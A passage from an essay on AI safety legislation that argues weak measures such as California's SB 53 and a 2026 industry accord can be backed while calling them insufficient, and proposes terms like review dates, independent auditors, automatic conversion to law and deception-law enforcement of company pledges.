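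The table also treats the two paths as alternatives, but a legislator can vote for a weak bill and also sponsor a strong one. Carlsmith rejects a similar choice between restraining AI and doing technical safety work. He supports significant effort on restraint and thinks even temporary success could help a lot, but he disagrees with people who would nearly abandon technical work to campaign for it.

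### Supporting a measure while calling it insufficient

People can support a weak measure and still say it isn't enough. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the California law "a good first step" but "woefully inadequate" as a national framework. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough." ARI identifies four gaps. The state has no systematic way to check compliance, the law sets no minimum standard for what companies promise, and Congress would find such a law hard to update. SB 53 also doesn't provide for emergencies, so a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use doesn't have to reduce it.

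A list like this is much more useful than a general reservation, because each gap can become a clause in the next bill. The SAFE AI Act of late 2026 would fill at least three of the four gaps, with government evaluators, safety standards and a power to halt dangerous models. Dario Amodei's comment when he signed the White House accord was too vague to turn into an amendment. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

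Some people who want to stop superintelligence already support partial measures. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute governance team's website, praises a Senate bill that would require developers to give the Department of Energy detailed information about advanced models before deploying them. The author calls the bill "a great first step" but notes that it wouldn't cover models during training or internal use, or deal with developers abroad. Because the bill directly addresses loss of control and superintelligence, people can support it without hiding those fears.

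Soares's position is also compatible with this. He suggests telling a senator plainly what you believe and meanwhile working together "in areas where our interests overlap". In the discussion below his post, he applied the same standard to AI developers. He thought it would be courageous for one to say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that they were building it because they expected to do so more safely than the next person. (He considered the work itself perhaps a bit cowardly.)

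Some supporters who thought a group wanted a global halt may be confused when it backs transparency rules. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* predicts that the group would lose only a few people this way. The carbon tax experiments are also encouraging, because telling people how little the mild measure would achieve restored support for the tax and barely reduced support for the mild measure.

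### Terms worth asking for

People can also make their support conditional. This works only if their support is valuable and they would otherwise withhold it, so a senator with a deciding vote can ask for much more than a small campaign group can. Five terms would make a weak measure easier to strengthen.

A fixed review date puts the subject back on the agenda without a new campaign. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, requires that Congress receive a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. For AI, a review after five years would probably be useless. Even an early review may achieve little if legislators can ignore it, as they can ignore the annual recommendations that California's Department of Technology must make.

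The measure should also name an outside verifier, or at least say who chooses one. Otherwise a company can hire the least demanding auditor it can find. ARI expects enforcement of SB 53 to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the accord's auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. The agency could then act on their findings. The same article notes that in September 2026 California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, which could help define what the auditors have to check.

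Verification is especially useful when each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Carlsmith argues that the risk of extinction could put rival countries in that position. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, it makes sense to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which may well outweigh the benefits of winning. However, a government that thinks the risk is negligible may rush even if it can verify that its rival is holding back.

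Auditors' findings help outsiders only if someone publishes them. Companies could withhold details that would help hackers but still have to disclose what the auditor examined, what it concluded and which problems remain. A commenter on *Shift resources to advocacy now* argued that making a company report bad things gives it a strong incentive to reduce them, even without further rules. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how strong a measure is. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that the Trump administration's control over model releases now amounts to a licensing regime, built without Congress and in "near-total secrecy". If so, the government is restricting companies more than the word "voluntary" suggests, but outsiders can't judge whether it does so well, and the next official could quietly stop.

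Automatic conversion would turn a pledge into law on a set date or after a specified failure. The accord sets no date for turning its steps into law, but Congress could pass a law now making them binding on every large developer from January 2028 unless it votes otherwise. Opponents would then need to win a vote to stop the rules, instead of supporters needing one to create them. Congress did something similar for hazardous waste in 1984, when it arranged for bans on burying certain wastes to take effect automatically if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for writing treatment standards. The agency met most of those deadlines.

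Conversion would merge the second and third steps of the earlier example, raising the chance of success from 22% to 36% if nothing else changed. But companies would fight such a law harder than the modest one, which has a 60% chance of passing. It would still be worth proposing if its own chance of passing stayed above 36%.

The last term is that a federal measure should leave stronger state rules alone. A weak federal law that overrides them would certainly remove existing protections, whereas most other predictions of displacement rest on guesses about how politicians and voters will react. ARI points out that state legislatures can revise their laws fairly often, while updating a federal law can take years. The usual solution is a clause that makes the federal rules a minimum and lets states go further. Such a clause could lose votes, because many Republicans want a single national standard.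 Supporters who have to trade it away should at least compare what the federal bill adds with what the states would lose. States can also override cities. Late amendments to California's SB 53 barred local rules on frontier models, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

### When a law against deception could enforce a pledge

Old laws can sometimes apply to new technology. Wildeford recounts that regulators fined a political consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on automated calls after he used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Laws against deception could similarly apply to AI companies' safety promises.

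David Sacks, Trump's adviser, argued after the accord that existing law would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied, according to The News International, that such laws apply only after the damage is done. The Federal Trade Commission can bring a deception case before then, because the false claim is itself the violation. It can act when a company's claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models and no auditor had, the Commission would have a fairly simple case. It would struggle with a promise of "robust" controls, because nobody could prove they weren't robust. Campaigners can therefore make a pledge easier to enforce by getting the company to repeat it to customers as a specific claim, with dates.

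California's SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false statements, including about whether they follow their own frameworks. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators added an exemption before passing the bill, for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They also cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Investor lawsuits could be a much larger threat to a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic now does, because US securities law bans false statements that would matter to investors.

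None of these laws would stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise. Anthropic, for example, publicly withdrew its general promise to pause, which would be hard to call deceptive. A pledge could partly address this by requiring 90 days' public notice before a company weakens it, giving legislators time to decide whether to make the old promise binding.
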